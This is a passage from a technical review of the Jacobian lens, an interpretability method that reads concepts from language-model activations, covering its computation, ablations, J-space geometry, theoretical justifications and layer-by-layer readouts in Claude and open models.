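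This procedure sums over the target positions $t'$, whereas the formula for $J_\ell$ appears to average over them. Two later papers, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), write the sum explicitly. For passages of equal length, summing gives the same matrix as an equal average over all pairs of positions, apart from a constant factor that the final normalization removes. Averaging over the later positions separately for each $t$ would give a different result, because positions near the end of a passage have few successors, so each of their pairs would count for more.

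The last layer provides a simple check of the code. No layers remain above it, so a change at one position affects only that position, and the Jacobian from a position to itself is the identity. A passage of $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$, of which only $S$ pair a position with itself. The average over pairs should therefore be the identity multiplied by $2/(S+1)$. *JLence*, an independent implementation tested on open Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, obtained exactly this value. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity also reproduced the logit lens exactly. When the program nudged activations and measured the result, the Jacobian's prediction was off by 0.5% to 2.1%. These checks show that the code computes the right derivative, but they don't test whether the resulting words describe the activation well.

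Fitting the lens is slow but only has to be done once per model. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the method's compute requirements, reports timings for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 entries per activation and so needs 1,024 derivatives per passage. On a single modest GPU, 100 passages took 40 minutes, and 1,000 would take about 6.7 hours. Once the lens is fitted, reading one activation takes only about 2% more computation than with the logit lens, because multiplying by $W_U$ accounts for most of the computation in both.

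The sampling error in the matrix was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passages. The error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need roughly sixteen times as many passages to reach the same precision. The early layers also have a problem that more passages cannot fix, because no single matrix will describe the layers above well if they respond in a strongly nonlinear way.

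### How much the recipe matters

Gurnee and colleagues varied most of these choices on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the versions by how highly each lens ranked a known intermediate concept on six kinds of prompt, and by how much the model's output changed when they removed the lens's direction for that concept from the activations.

- **Target layer.** The lens they use by default on Sonnet 4.5 follows the change only to the second-to-last layer. Including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer specializes in adjusting the next-token prediction.
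- **Frozen attention.** A change in an activation can alter what attention copies from a position and also how strongly other positions attend to it. In this version, the researchers held the attention pattern fixed, so that only the copied content counted. Removing the resulting directions sometimes had a larger effect on the output.
- **Target positions.** One version counted only the effect on the present position, and another only the effect on later ones.
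- **Number of prompts.** They fitted lenses on anywhere from 1 to 1,000 passages. Ten were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and further passages brought modest gains. *Silent Alarm* uses 100.
- **Choice of text.** Leaving out the first few tokens of each passage, or positions followed by punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that their qualitative results do not depend on these choices. That seems right for most of the choices, but the choice of target positions matters more than the others. The version limited to the present position ranked intermediate concepts only mildly better than the logit lens did, so much of the J-lens's advantage on that measure seems to come from later positions.

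*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* ran a similar comparison on the open model Qwen3-8B, using the same six kinds of prompt and lenses fitted on 200 examples. It counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. It also tried keeping only the position pairs with the largest Jacobians, measured by the sum of their squared entries.

| Pairs of positions in the average | Cells, mean of six tasks | Cells, multi-hop questions |
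|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Present position only | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 |
| Largest 20% of pairs | 22.14 | 16.35 |
| Largest 1% of pairs | 16.45 | 13.26 |

The best choice of positions depends on the kind of concept. On multi-hop questions, which need an unstated step as the spider question does, using only later positions worked as well as the full lens, while using only the present position found a fifth fewer cells. On arithmetic with several operations, using only the present position found 12.75 cells, almost the same as the full lens, while using only later positions found 6.24.

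The same paper found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Since $J_\ell$ is an average of matrices, these few pairs largely determine it. Dropping the weakest 80% of pairs improved the mean count. However, the count rises when a lens shows the right concept in more places and does not fall when it shows wrong ones, so the higher count may overstate how much the lens improved.

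Two other modifications change the matrix more directly. On GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the unmodified lens matched the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens did. Mixing in some of the logit lens, by using $J_\ell + \lambda I$, improved the match at every layer, and at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275. However, the J-lens was not designed for this task, and the result comes from one small model. The R-lens, which *U-Space* (2026) compares with the J-lens in a study of uncertainty, alters the backward pass to limit the build-up of errors.

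### J-lens vectors

The matrix $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. These rows are the J-lens vectors. For a token $w$ with unembedding row $u_w$, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_{\ell,w} = J_\ell^\top u_w,$$

leaving aside the learned scaling in the final normalization. Its inner product with an activation gives the token's score in the readout before normalization. In the three-word example, the vector for "spider" is the first row of $J$, which is $(0, 0, 0.9)$, and its inner product with $h$ is 0.81.

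The vector $v_{\ell,w}$ is also the direction in which a small change of a given size to the activation raises the score of $w$ the most, on average over contexts and counting later positions. Researchers can therefore use it to look for one concept without ranking the whole vocabulary, or add it to an activation to strengthen that concept. Because the effect is an average, it may not occur on a particular prompt.

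"Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it has no vector of its own. On a transcript about blackmail, the lens's closest match was the fragment "black". For such words, Gurnee and colleagues propose a separate method that averages the activations that occur just before a model would output the word.

### What the J-space is

A model has far more tokens than entries in its residual stream. GPT-2 medium, for example, has 50,257 J-lens vectors at each layer and only 1,024 dimensions to hold them. One can usually write any activation as a weighted sum of such vectors, in infinitely many ways, so the fact that a sum exists reveals nothing about the activation. Gurnee and colleagues add two restrictions. The sum may use only a small number $k$ of the vectors, and no weight may be negative:

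$$h \approx \sum_{w \in S} a_w\, v_{\ell,w}, \qquad |S| \le k, \quad a_w \ge 0.$$

The J-space at a layer is the set of all points that such a sum can express exactly. The limit $k$ is partly a matter of choice. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) gives it as at most 25, the maximum Gurnee and colleagues usually use. According to *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues arrived at their maximum by adding vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would, which typically happened at around 25 in the middle layers.

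Most activations are not in the J-space. Each can be split into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. At every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance on average.

Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every group of 25 tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary has more than $10^{92}$ such groups. Gurnee and colleagues instead use an approximate method called gradient pursuit. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder and picks the J-lens vector that best matches it. It then adjusts the weights of the vectors chosen so far to reduce the error, computes the new remainder, and repeats until it has $k$ vectors. The result differs from the top of an ordinary readout, where "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" may all appear if their vectors are similar. Once gradient pursuit has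 chosen one of them, the remainder contains little of that direction, so the next choice is likely to be a different concept.

The J-space is a union of cones, though readers often take it for a subspace because of its name. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and every multiple of each point, including negative multiples. The J-space has neither property. In the three-word example with $k = 1$, it consists of three rays from the origin, along $(0, 0, 0.9)$ for "spider", $(0, 1, 0.1)$ for "eight" and $(1, 0, 0)$ for "web". The sum of the first and the last, $(1, 0, 0.9)$, is on none of the rays, and neither is $(0, 0, -0.9)$. For larger $k$, each group of $k$ vectors gives a cone instead of a ray. The formula in the appendix of Gurnee and colleagues' paper adds to the confusion because it uses the full span of each group, which allows negative weights, while the text around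 it describes cones.

The smallest subspace that contains the whole J-space is usually the entire residual stream, so removing that subspace would remove everything. Gurnee and colleagues instead remove the J-space component of each activation, which involves different tokens at different positions. *JLence* used a different intervention in one of its tests, deleting one fixed set of directions everywhere.

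Barez and colleagues describe the J-space as the range of layers in which the lens works best, but every layer has its own J-space, even if its readouts are poor. Murphy and Brostow use the term for the geometry of the whole collection of J-lens vectors, and note that this departs from the original definition.

Murphy and Brostow also point out that the J-space depends on the choice of coordinates, which makes it less fundamental than it may appear. J-lens vectors are directions for reading activations, so under a change of coordinates $M$ they become $M^{-\top}v$, as in the algebra of Yao and colleagues. The J-space, however, uses the same vectors as building blocks for activations, which would have to become $Mv$. The two rules agree only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection, perhaps combined with uniform scaling. Under any other change of coordinates, an activation could enter or leave the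 J-space even if the layers above compensated and the model behaved exactly as before.

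## What theory says an averaged Jacobian measures

A Jacobian accurately describes only the effect of small changes to the activation on a single prompt. But the J-lens averages Jacobians over many prompts and multiplies the average by the whole activation, which is not a small change.

Averaging alone causes no problem for small changes. Murphy and Brostow point out that a J-lens vector is exactly the direction of steepest average effect, regardless of how the activations are distributed, because the average of $J^\top u_w$ over contexts equals the averaged Jacobian's transpose times $u_w$. Multiplying a whole activation by the averaged Jacobian needs a different justification.

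### Stein's lemma and the best linear predictor

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* bases its justification on regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer activation at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the middle activation $h$. The best linear predictor of $f(h)$ is the map $Wh+b$ with the smallest expected squared error, and its slope is

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

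Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)$ is the matrix of covariances between each entry of the output and each entry of $h$. Calculating this slope requires only pairs of activations and outputs, not derivatives.

Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, connects the two. Take a single number $h$ with probability density $p$. Its average derivative is

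$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh.$$

The second step is integration by parts, and it holds if $f(h)p(h)$ shrinks to zero as $h$ becomes very large in either direction. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) density with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies $p'(h) = -(h-\mu)\,p(h)/\sigma^2$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)}{\sigma^2},$$

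which is the regression slope. The same argument works for vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f,h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = W^*.$$

If activations were Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian would be the slope of the best linear predictor of the final state. Multiplying a whole activation by it would give the best linear prediction, apart from a constant.

The function $f(h) = h^3$, with derivative $3h^2$, illustrates how the average derivative and the regression slope depend on the distribution of $h$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$, and the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^3 \cdot h] = \mathbb{E}[h^4] = 3$. If $h$ is instead $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the mean and variance are the same and the average derivative is still 3, but the regression slope is 1. The regression line fits perfectly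 in this case because $h^3 = h$ at both points.

### Two errors and a missing context

The two cases illustrate the two errors that *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* distinguishes. The nonlinear error is what remains after the best linear prediction. In the Gaussian case, $h^3$ has a variance of 15 and the line $3h$ accounts for 9 of it, which leaves 6. The non-Gaussian error is the gap between the regression slope and the average derivative. In the two-point case this gap is $1 - 3 = -2$, and the nonlinear error is zero.

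The paper estimated both errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both shrank towards the last layer, as did the lens's measured error. According to the paper, this explains why J-lens readouts are poor in early layers. Its formula for the total error adds the squared nonlinear error to $\lVert W^* - \mathbb{E}[J]\rVert_F^2$. However, this adds an error in predicted activations to a difference between matrices. To measure prediction error, the second term should be $\lVert (W^* - \mathbb{E}[J])\,\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert_F^2$, which is the same only if $\Sigma$ is the identity. The trend across layers may survive this correction, but the reported totals are hard to interpret.

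Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The averaged Jacobian is therefore not guaranteed to equal the regression slope. The two may still be close, since the gap also depends on how curved $f$ is, and for a linear $f$ they are equal under any distribution.

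The derivation also treats the final state as a function of one activation, although it depends on activations at other positions too. Suppose the final state is $h + c$, where $c$ comes from another position, $h$ and $c$ each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because it holds $c$ fixed. The regression slope on $h$ is 1.6, because $c$ tends to be higher when $h$ is higher. The two differ even though everything is Gaussian and linear. The derivative is arguably better for reading one activation, because a regression would attribute effects from elsewhere in the prompt to that activation.

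The J-lens approximates what the paper calls the "optimal linear readout", a regression that is optimal for predicting final activations. But training the tuned lens showed that a map can predict the output well by skipping the intermediate concept, so a J-lens that matched the regression exactly would not necessarily be better at finding "spider".

### Activations that never occur

In the two-point example, the functions $h^3$ and $h$ agree at every value that $h$ takes, but their average derivatives are 3 and 1. The averages differ because a derivative depends on how a function behaves near the observed points, including at values that never occur. Mackey and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, two smooth functions can agree on every activation that occurs and still have different averaged Jacobians.

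They split each Jacobian into a tangent part and a normal part at right angles to it, much as they split the activations of their small network. For the tangent part they derive an explicit formula under the linear representation hypothesis. It assumes that the concept directions $c_i$ are at right angles and that their strengths $a_i$ are independent, with each following the positive half of a bell curve of scale $\sigma_i$. The averaged tangent part then maps $c_i$ to

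$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\big(f(h) - f(h - a_i c_i)\big)\big].$$

This is a weighted average of the difference the concept makes to the final state, which is close to what a lens should measure.

In practice, however, the tangent part performs worse than the normal part. On six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts, the full J-lens for LLaMA-3.2 3B placed the concept in its top ten in 60% of cases, compared with 54% for a lens built from the normal parts and 39% for one built from the tangent parts. The tangent parts largely cancelled when averaged, especially in the later layers. The gap may narrow, because the tangent lens for one model was still improving with more text and estimates of the tangent directions are rough. As things stand, much of the J-lens's success depends on how a model responds to activations slightly unlike any it produces. Mackey and colleagues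 suggest that training shapes these responses too, which would explain why they are informative.

### How opposite effects cancel

Suppose a direction marks a question as reversed. Strengthening it raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so it contributes nothing to the J-lens score of "yes", even though it changes the score in every context. A direction that always raises the score of "yes" by 0.5 contributes more.

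Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a formula. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the averaged response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

- **Magnitude**, $a(v)$, is the average size of the response in individual contexts and at individual later positions.
- **Lag coherence**, $\rho_\tau(v)$, is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions within each context.
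- **Context coherence**, $\rho_c(v)$, is the fraction of this that remains after averaging over contexts.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the response always has size 2, is the same at every later position, and points one way in three quarters of contexts and the opposite way in the rest, then the factors are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the averaged response has size 1.

The formula holds by definition and does not require Gaussian activations. It implies that the J-lens gives more weight to directions whose effects are strong, persist across positions and are similar in different contexts. It should therefore detect a topic better than a part of speech, which changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants of the lens that multiply the responses by a wave along the token positions before averaging, to pick out information that changes quickly. Their analysis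 averages only over later positions, whereas the J-lens also includes the current one.

None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. To show this, Ostrow and colleagues construct a case with two equally strong directions. The first has the same effect everywhere, while the second changes sign between contexts and from one token to the next. The average keeps only the first, whether it carries nearly all of the activations' variance or almost none. They consider this consistent with the small share of variance in Claude's J-space, though it does not imply that the share must be small.

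### An average unlike its members

Cancellation can also change the overall character of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. Consider

$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0\\ 0 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average scales all directions equally. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the average also has a flat spectrum for larger matrices that share steeply falling singular values, if those values are assigned to directions at random.

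To see whether real models show a similar mismatch, they computed 768 exact Jacobians in each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The Jacobians came from 96 texts, ranging from Wikipedia in six languages to code, poems and recipes. The averaged Jacobian lay apart from the individual ones in a two-dimensional plot of their 100 largest singular values. The comparison covered only the path from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead, but it is still a good reason not to treat $J_\ell$ as a description of what the upper layers do on a typical prompt.

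The researchers tested the three factors in the same four models. They fitted a J-lens on Wikipedia articles, took the 50 directions with the largest averaged responses, and measured the factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. The J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones in all four models, and all three factors declined steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth. The leading directions maximize the product of the factors on the fitting text by construction, but the test shows that this pattern carries over to other kinds of text. Directions of greatest variance were far less ordered, although in Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens directions in magnitude after the fifth direction.

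A second test used small two-layer transformers for which the right answer was known. Three hidden states each moved around a ring of positions, and the model had to predict tokens that occasionally revealed the states. Ostrow and colleagues varied one property at a time and predicted how the lens would order the three states.

- **Persistence.** A state that lasts longer should have a larger magnitude. The order was as predicted in all eight training runs.
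- **Speed.** A state that moves around the ring faster should have a lower lag coherence. The order was as predicted in every run at the first layer tested and in all but one at the second.
- **Reversal.** A separate signal reversed the revealed value in none, an eighth or half of the cases, which should lower context coherence. The order was again as predicted, with more noise.

The state that was reversed half the time matches the "yes" example. Its context coherence would be zero in an ideal predictor but was much higher in the trained transformers, which had apparently learned to convert part of the reversed information into a form that has the same effect in every context. If large models do this too, the J-lens misses less through cancellation than the theory alone would suggest.

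The theory describes the leading directions of $J_\ell$, but readouts use J-lens vectors. Each J-lens vector mixes these directions, weighting each by its singular value and by how well its output matches the token, so coherence is only indirectly linked to a word's rank. The tests on large models also used only one layer, one fitting dataset and one range of later positions.

### Which positions dominate the average

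*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* finds two patterns among the few pairs of positions that largely determine the average. In the first, which it calls short horizons, positions mainly affect their own output or the output just after them. This pattern is most prominent in later layers. In the second, which it calls sparse concepts, a few positions affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. The paper approximates $J_\ell$ as the sum of the two.

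The total energy (the summed squared size of all the pairs' Jacobians) falls from early to late layers, which the paper attributes to the number of layers a change still has to pass through. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that one can rescale the residual stream by a different factor at each layer and adjust the network to compute the same function, but that this changes the size of the averaged Jacobian. Comparisons of raw size between layers may therefore reflect the scale of the activations. Rescaling affects all pairs in a layer equally, so it doesn't change the finding that a few pairs hold most of the energy within a layer.

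If the two patterns had separate functions, removing the pairs that link a position to itself should harm next-token prediction without affecting intermediate concepts. The paper measured prediction by counting how many consecutive layers, ending at the last, ranked the actual next token first. Removing those pairs lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.63 layers, but it also lowered the count of intermediate concepts, except on multi-hop questions. Keeping only the strongest 20% of all pairs, which had raised that count, also raised the prediction average to 1.00 layers. The paper concludes that the two functions are more entangled than the energy patterns suggest, and describes the work as still in progress.

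### Does averaging help?

The argument for averaging was that it separates a concept from how a single prompt uses it. Mackey and colleagues tested this by replacing the averaged Jacobian with each prompt's exact Jacobian. The table gives the median of the intermediate concept's best rank across the layers tested, first for the averaged Jacobian and then for the exact one. Lower ranks are better.

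| Kind of prompt | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Several languages | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Misspelled words | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |
| Unnamed associations | 2658 / 2502.5 | 1461.5 / 2247.5 | 114.5 / 980.5 |
| Rhymes | 1.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |

The exact Jacobian came closer than the averaged one to the model's actual output in all three models. In LLaMA, the divergence fell from 4.7 to 3.3. But the exact Jacobian usually ranked the intermediate concept lower. This supports the argument that an activation mostly affects the answer on a single prompt, and that averaging recovers the concept. Arithmetic is the exception, perhaps because a number's effect depends so much on the calculation around it that averaging cancels it out. However, a lens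 that merely favored numbers would also do well on these prompts.

There are options between one average and none. Petrowitsch and colleagues, for instance, average separately within eight clusters of activations.

### An exact map for a single input

Even the exact Jacobian of a prompt does not reproduce the model's output when multiplied by the activation, because the constant is missing. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a matrix that does reproduce it, called the detached Jacobian. The method relies on the fact that, in many open models, each nonlinear step has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. While taking derivatives, the method holds each $A(x)$ at the value it has on the current prompt. This freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization and the nonlinear factor in each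 MLP block. The model's output is then an exact sum over the input tokens,

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$ and $J_i^+$ is its detached Jacobian.

The activation function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ illustrates the difference. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881, and the output is 1.762. Multiplying $x$ by the frozen slope, 0.881, gives this output exactly, while multiplying it by the ordinary derivative, 1.091, gives 2.182. If $x$ rises to 2.1, the true output is 1.871. Adding 0.1 times the ordinary derivative to the starting output predicts this correctly, while the frozen slope gives 1.850.

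Golden's relative error was about $10^{-6}$ at ordinary numerical precision, and in the later *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* it was below $10^{-13}$ at double precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. Exactness alone is weak evidence that the matrices describe the computation, because infinitely many matrices map one given vector to another. These matrices are interesting because they follow the model's own steps. In a pilot test, Golden took the detached Jacobian from a middle layer on "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the activations for "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Two other models also mentioned the bridge in similar tests, so the matrices seem to carry content from one prompt to another.

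The detached Jacobian is exact but lacks most of what makes the J-lens useful for reading concepts. It is valid for only one input, so even a slightly different input requires a new set of matrices. Computing them for an eight-token prompt took about ten seconds on Llama 3.2 3B, whereas a fitted J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per activation. The method also freezes attention and the other nonlinear factors, so it omits any effect a change would have through them and does not predict what an intervention would do. Without averaging, it also cannot separate a concept from its use. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, an exact map has to lead to the model's answer, "8".

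*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces the R-lens, which freezes the normalization divisors and part of each MLP block but still averages over contexts, as the J-lens does.

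## What the readouts show from the first layer to the last

Applying a lens at every layer of a model that is running normally shows how the content changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the J-lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". At intermediate layers the top tokens included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery". Over a range of later layers "orange" ranked first, sometimes with "lemon" also ranked highly. In the last few layers the readout changed to "edly", the text the model was about to write.

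Readouts from many other texts follow a similar pattern, and the researchers divide Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. In the sensory band, up to about L38, the J-lens shows little that a person can interpret. In the workspace band, from about L38 to L92, it often shows abstract concepts that persist from one token to the next. In the motor band, after L92, it mostly shows the next token. The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it at once, but the evidence for the bands does not depend on this analogy.

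The edges are approximate. The analysis used 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart, so only two are above L92. Gurnee and colleagues note that this sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

### Five measures behind the bands

The first measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the J-lens vectors of two layers. Comparing each word's vectors directly could mislead, because all the directions may have rotated between the layers while the words kept the same arrangement relative to each other. CKA compares the arrangements. At each layer one subtracts the mean from the vectors and records the inner product of every pair of tokens in a table $K$. The similarity of layers $i$ and $j$ is then

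$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{\langle K_i, K_j\rangle_F}{\lVert K_i\rVert_F\,\lVert K_j\rVert_F}.$$

Suppose that at one layer "spider" and "ant" are both at $(1,0)$ and "piano" is at $(-2,0)$. At a second layer, all three vectors have turned by 90 degrees. The dot products between them are the same as before, so the CKA between the two layers is still 1. At a third layer, "spider" and "piano" are at $(1,0)$ and "ant" is at $(-2,0)$. The third layer's CKA with the first is 0.25, because "spider" is now grouped with "piano" instead of "ant".

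In Sonnet 4.5, CKA between all pairs of layers gives a map with three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle part and a short final part. Layers within a block arrange the vocabulary similarly. The map doesn't show what the layers do, but the other four measures help determine this.

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where the model's top prediction is among the first few tokens of the J-lens readout. It is near zero in most of the early layers, increases slightly at about L38, rises slowly through the middle band and then jumps in the last few layers. This jump is the clearest sign of the middle band's upper edge.

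Excess kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. For a readout with scores $z_w$, mean $\bar z$ and standard deviation $s$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_w\left(\frac{z_w-\bar z}{s}\right)^4 - 3.$$

Excess kurtosis is 0 for scores that follow a bell curve, as random noise might, and about 995 if one token in a thousand scores 1 and all the others score 0. In Sonnet 4.5, it stays near zero for the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again in the last few. A high value means the readout is selective, but the selected words could still be wrong.

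Autocorrelation measures how much the readout persists across nearby positions. The researchers counted how often the same token ranked first in the readout at two nearby positions, and compared this with the rate after shuffling the positions, because common tokens sometimes match by chance. The early layers were close to the shuffled rate. Autocorrelation rose sharply at about L38, peaked in the middle band and fell back towards chance in the last layers, where the readout changes with every predicted token.

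The last measure is effective dimension, the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the J-lens vectors. This fraction is small in the early layers. If the vectors for many thousands of tokens lie close to a few directions, the lens can hardly distinguish those tokens. At about L38 the vectors spread out over most of the dimensions, and they spread a little further near the output.

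| Measure | Up to about L38 | About L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | First block | Long middle block | Short last block |
| Next-token accuracy | Mostly near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
| Autocorrelation | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Effective dimension | Small | Large | Slightly larger |

All five measures use the J-lens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They could all change at L38 because the lens starts to work there, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the earlier layers lack such content.

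They did find a change at a similar depth without using the lens. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. At each layer they measured where the activation was on the line between the results for the two pure countries. In early layers its position roughly followed the proportions of the blend. From about L38 it was usually near one end, and it switched abruptly to the other when the proportions crossed some threshold. This suggests that something in the model itself changes at around L38. The change was spread over many layers, though, as the range of blends that gave intermediate positions shrank steeply between about L21 and L42. The J-lens also showed the names of unblended countries after only a few layers, so the early band is not completely empty.

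### How much the middle band holds

Gurnee and colleagues also measured occupancy, the number of J-lens vectors active in an activation at one time. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and levels off at about 25 in the middle band. They based their usual limit for the J-space on this number, which is a median. Occupancy varies with the context.

At the five layers measured in the middle band, the vectors explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

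Results from sparse autoencoders also suggest that most of what the model represents is outside the J-space. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Apart from features that only promote the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary pointed strongly towards a small set of J-lens vectors. Many of the others represented details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the loop variable in code.

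An occupancy of 25 can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In another test, Claude read lists of 80 words, and the researchers checked at each comma which of the words were in the top 25 at any layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became, and only one or two were present at a single layer, L79. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. When a list changed from animals to colors, the animals disappeared within a few words. The J-lens vectors for many animals may together represent a single idea, "animals".

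*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* ran a similar list test on three open models and found between 0.7 and 2.4 words, which it compares with "about 25" for Claude. The comparison is not valid because the figure of 25 counts vectors, not words. The paper's own numbers also depended heavily on the method, rising to between 2.0 and 4.9 words when counted by gradient pursuit instead of by rank. The paper therefore treats its results as limits of the measurement, not of the models' memory.

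### Three steps of arithmetic

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Worked in the written order, the calculation has two intermediate results, 21 and then 42. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the J-lens ranks of all three numbers at the last position. None was prominent in the first third of the model. They then rose together through the first part of the middle band and separated at around L71, when 21 reached the top. The number 42 reached the top about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

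The ranks of 42 and 49 improved well before 21 ranked first. Part of this early rise may reflect only that the model is processing a number of roughly the right size. The order in which the numbers reach first place is more informative. It is consistent with a model that computes one result after another, but also with one that computes several results early in a form the lens cannot decode and converts them later. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the readouts alone, but interventions on the same prompt support the first.

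Gurnee and colleagues broke Sonnet 4.5's activations for the same calculation into J-lens vectors. The three results again appeared in order. Near misses, including "twent", 26 and 29, also appeared around 21. The number 2 never appeared as a separate concept, but "doubled" did, so the model may treat "times two" as a single operation. The first addition left little trace except its result. A readout can thus show some steps of a calculation and omit others that the model must have carried out in some form.

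### When the word and the property come apart

The citrus example suggests that the model represented fruit while it copied the sentence, but this may be partly because the instruction mentioned citrus fruits. When Gurnee and colleagues named a concept in the prompt without asking the model to think about it, the concept still reached the top of the J-lens readout on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised the rate only a little. Without any mention or instruction, the rate was about zero.

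The J-lens readout shows whether the model represents a concept in a form close to its name, which can differ from how the model represents a property of the text. When the researchers gave Claude a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, "Python" rose in the readout. They also trained a linear probe to distinguish real Python from other code, and removed the part of the probe inside the J-space. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, whereas real Python code changed it a great deal. Conversely, a past-tense sentence shifted the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

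*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* goes further, arguing that the J-lens can show only content that is influencing the next token. It gives this as the reason its models showed no sign of a concept they had been asked to think about. The argument seems too strong. The lens uses a fixed average over other texts, so a direction that usually affects the output will appear in a readout even if it has no effect on the current prompt. In Claude, "orange" appeared in the readout while the model was writing about a painting.

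### The same depth through other lenses

The tuned lens gives a different profile because it is trained to predict the model's output. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, its readouts are mostly very common words, and Gupta and colleagues found that about 80% of these differ from the model's final prediction. When the first-layer word is outside the hundred most common, the final prediction differs almost every time. This fits their view that the model makes an initial guess and refines it in later layers, but a lens that showed "the" at every position would also differ from most final predictions.

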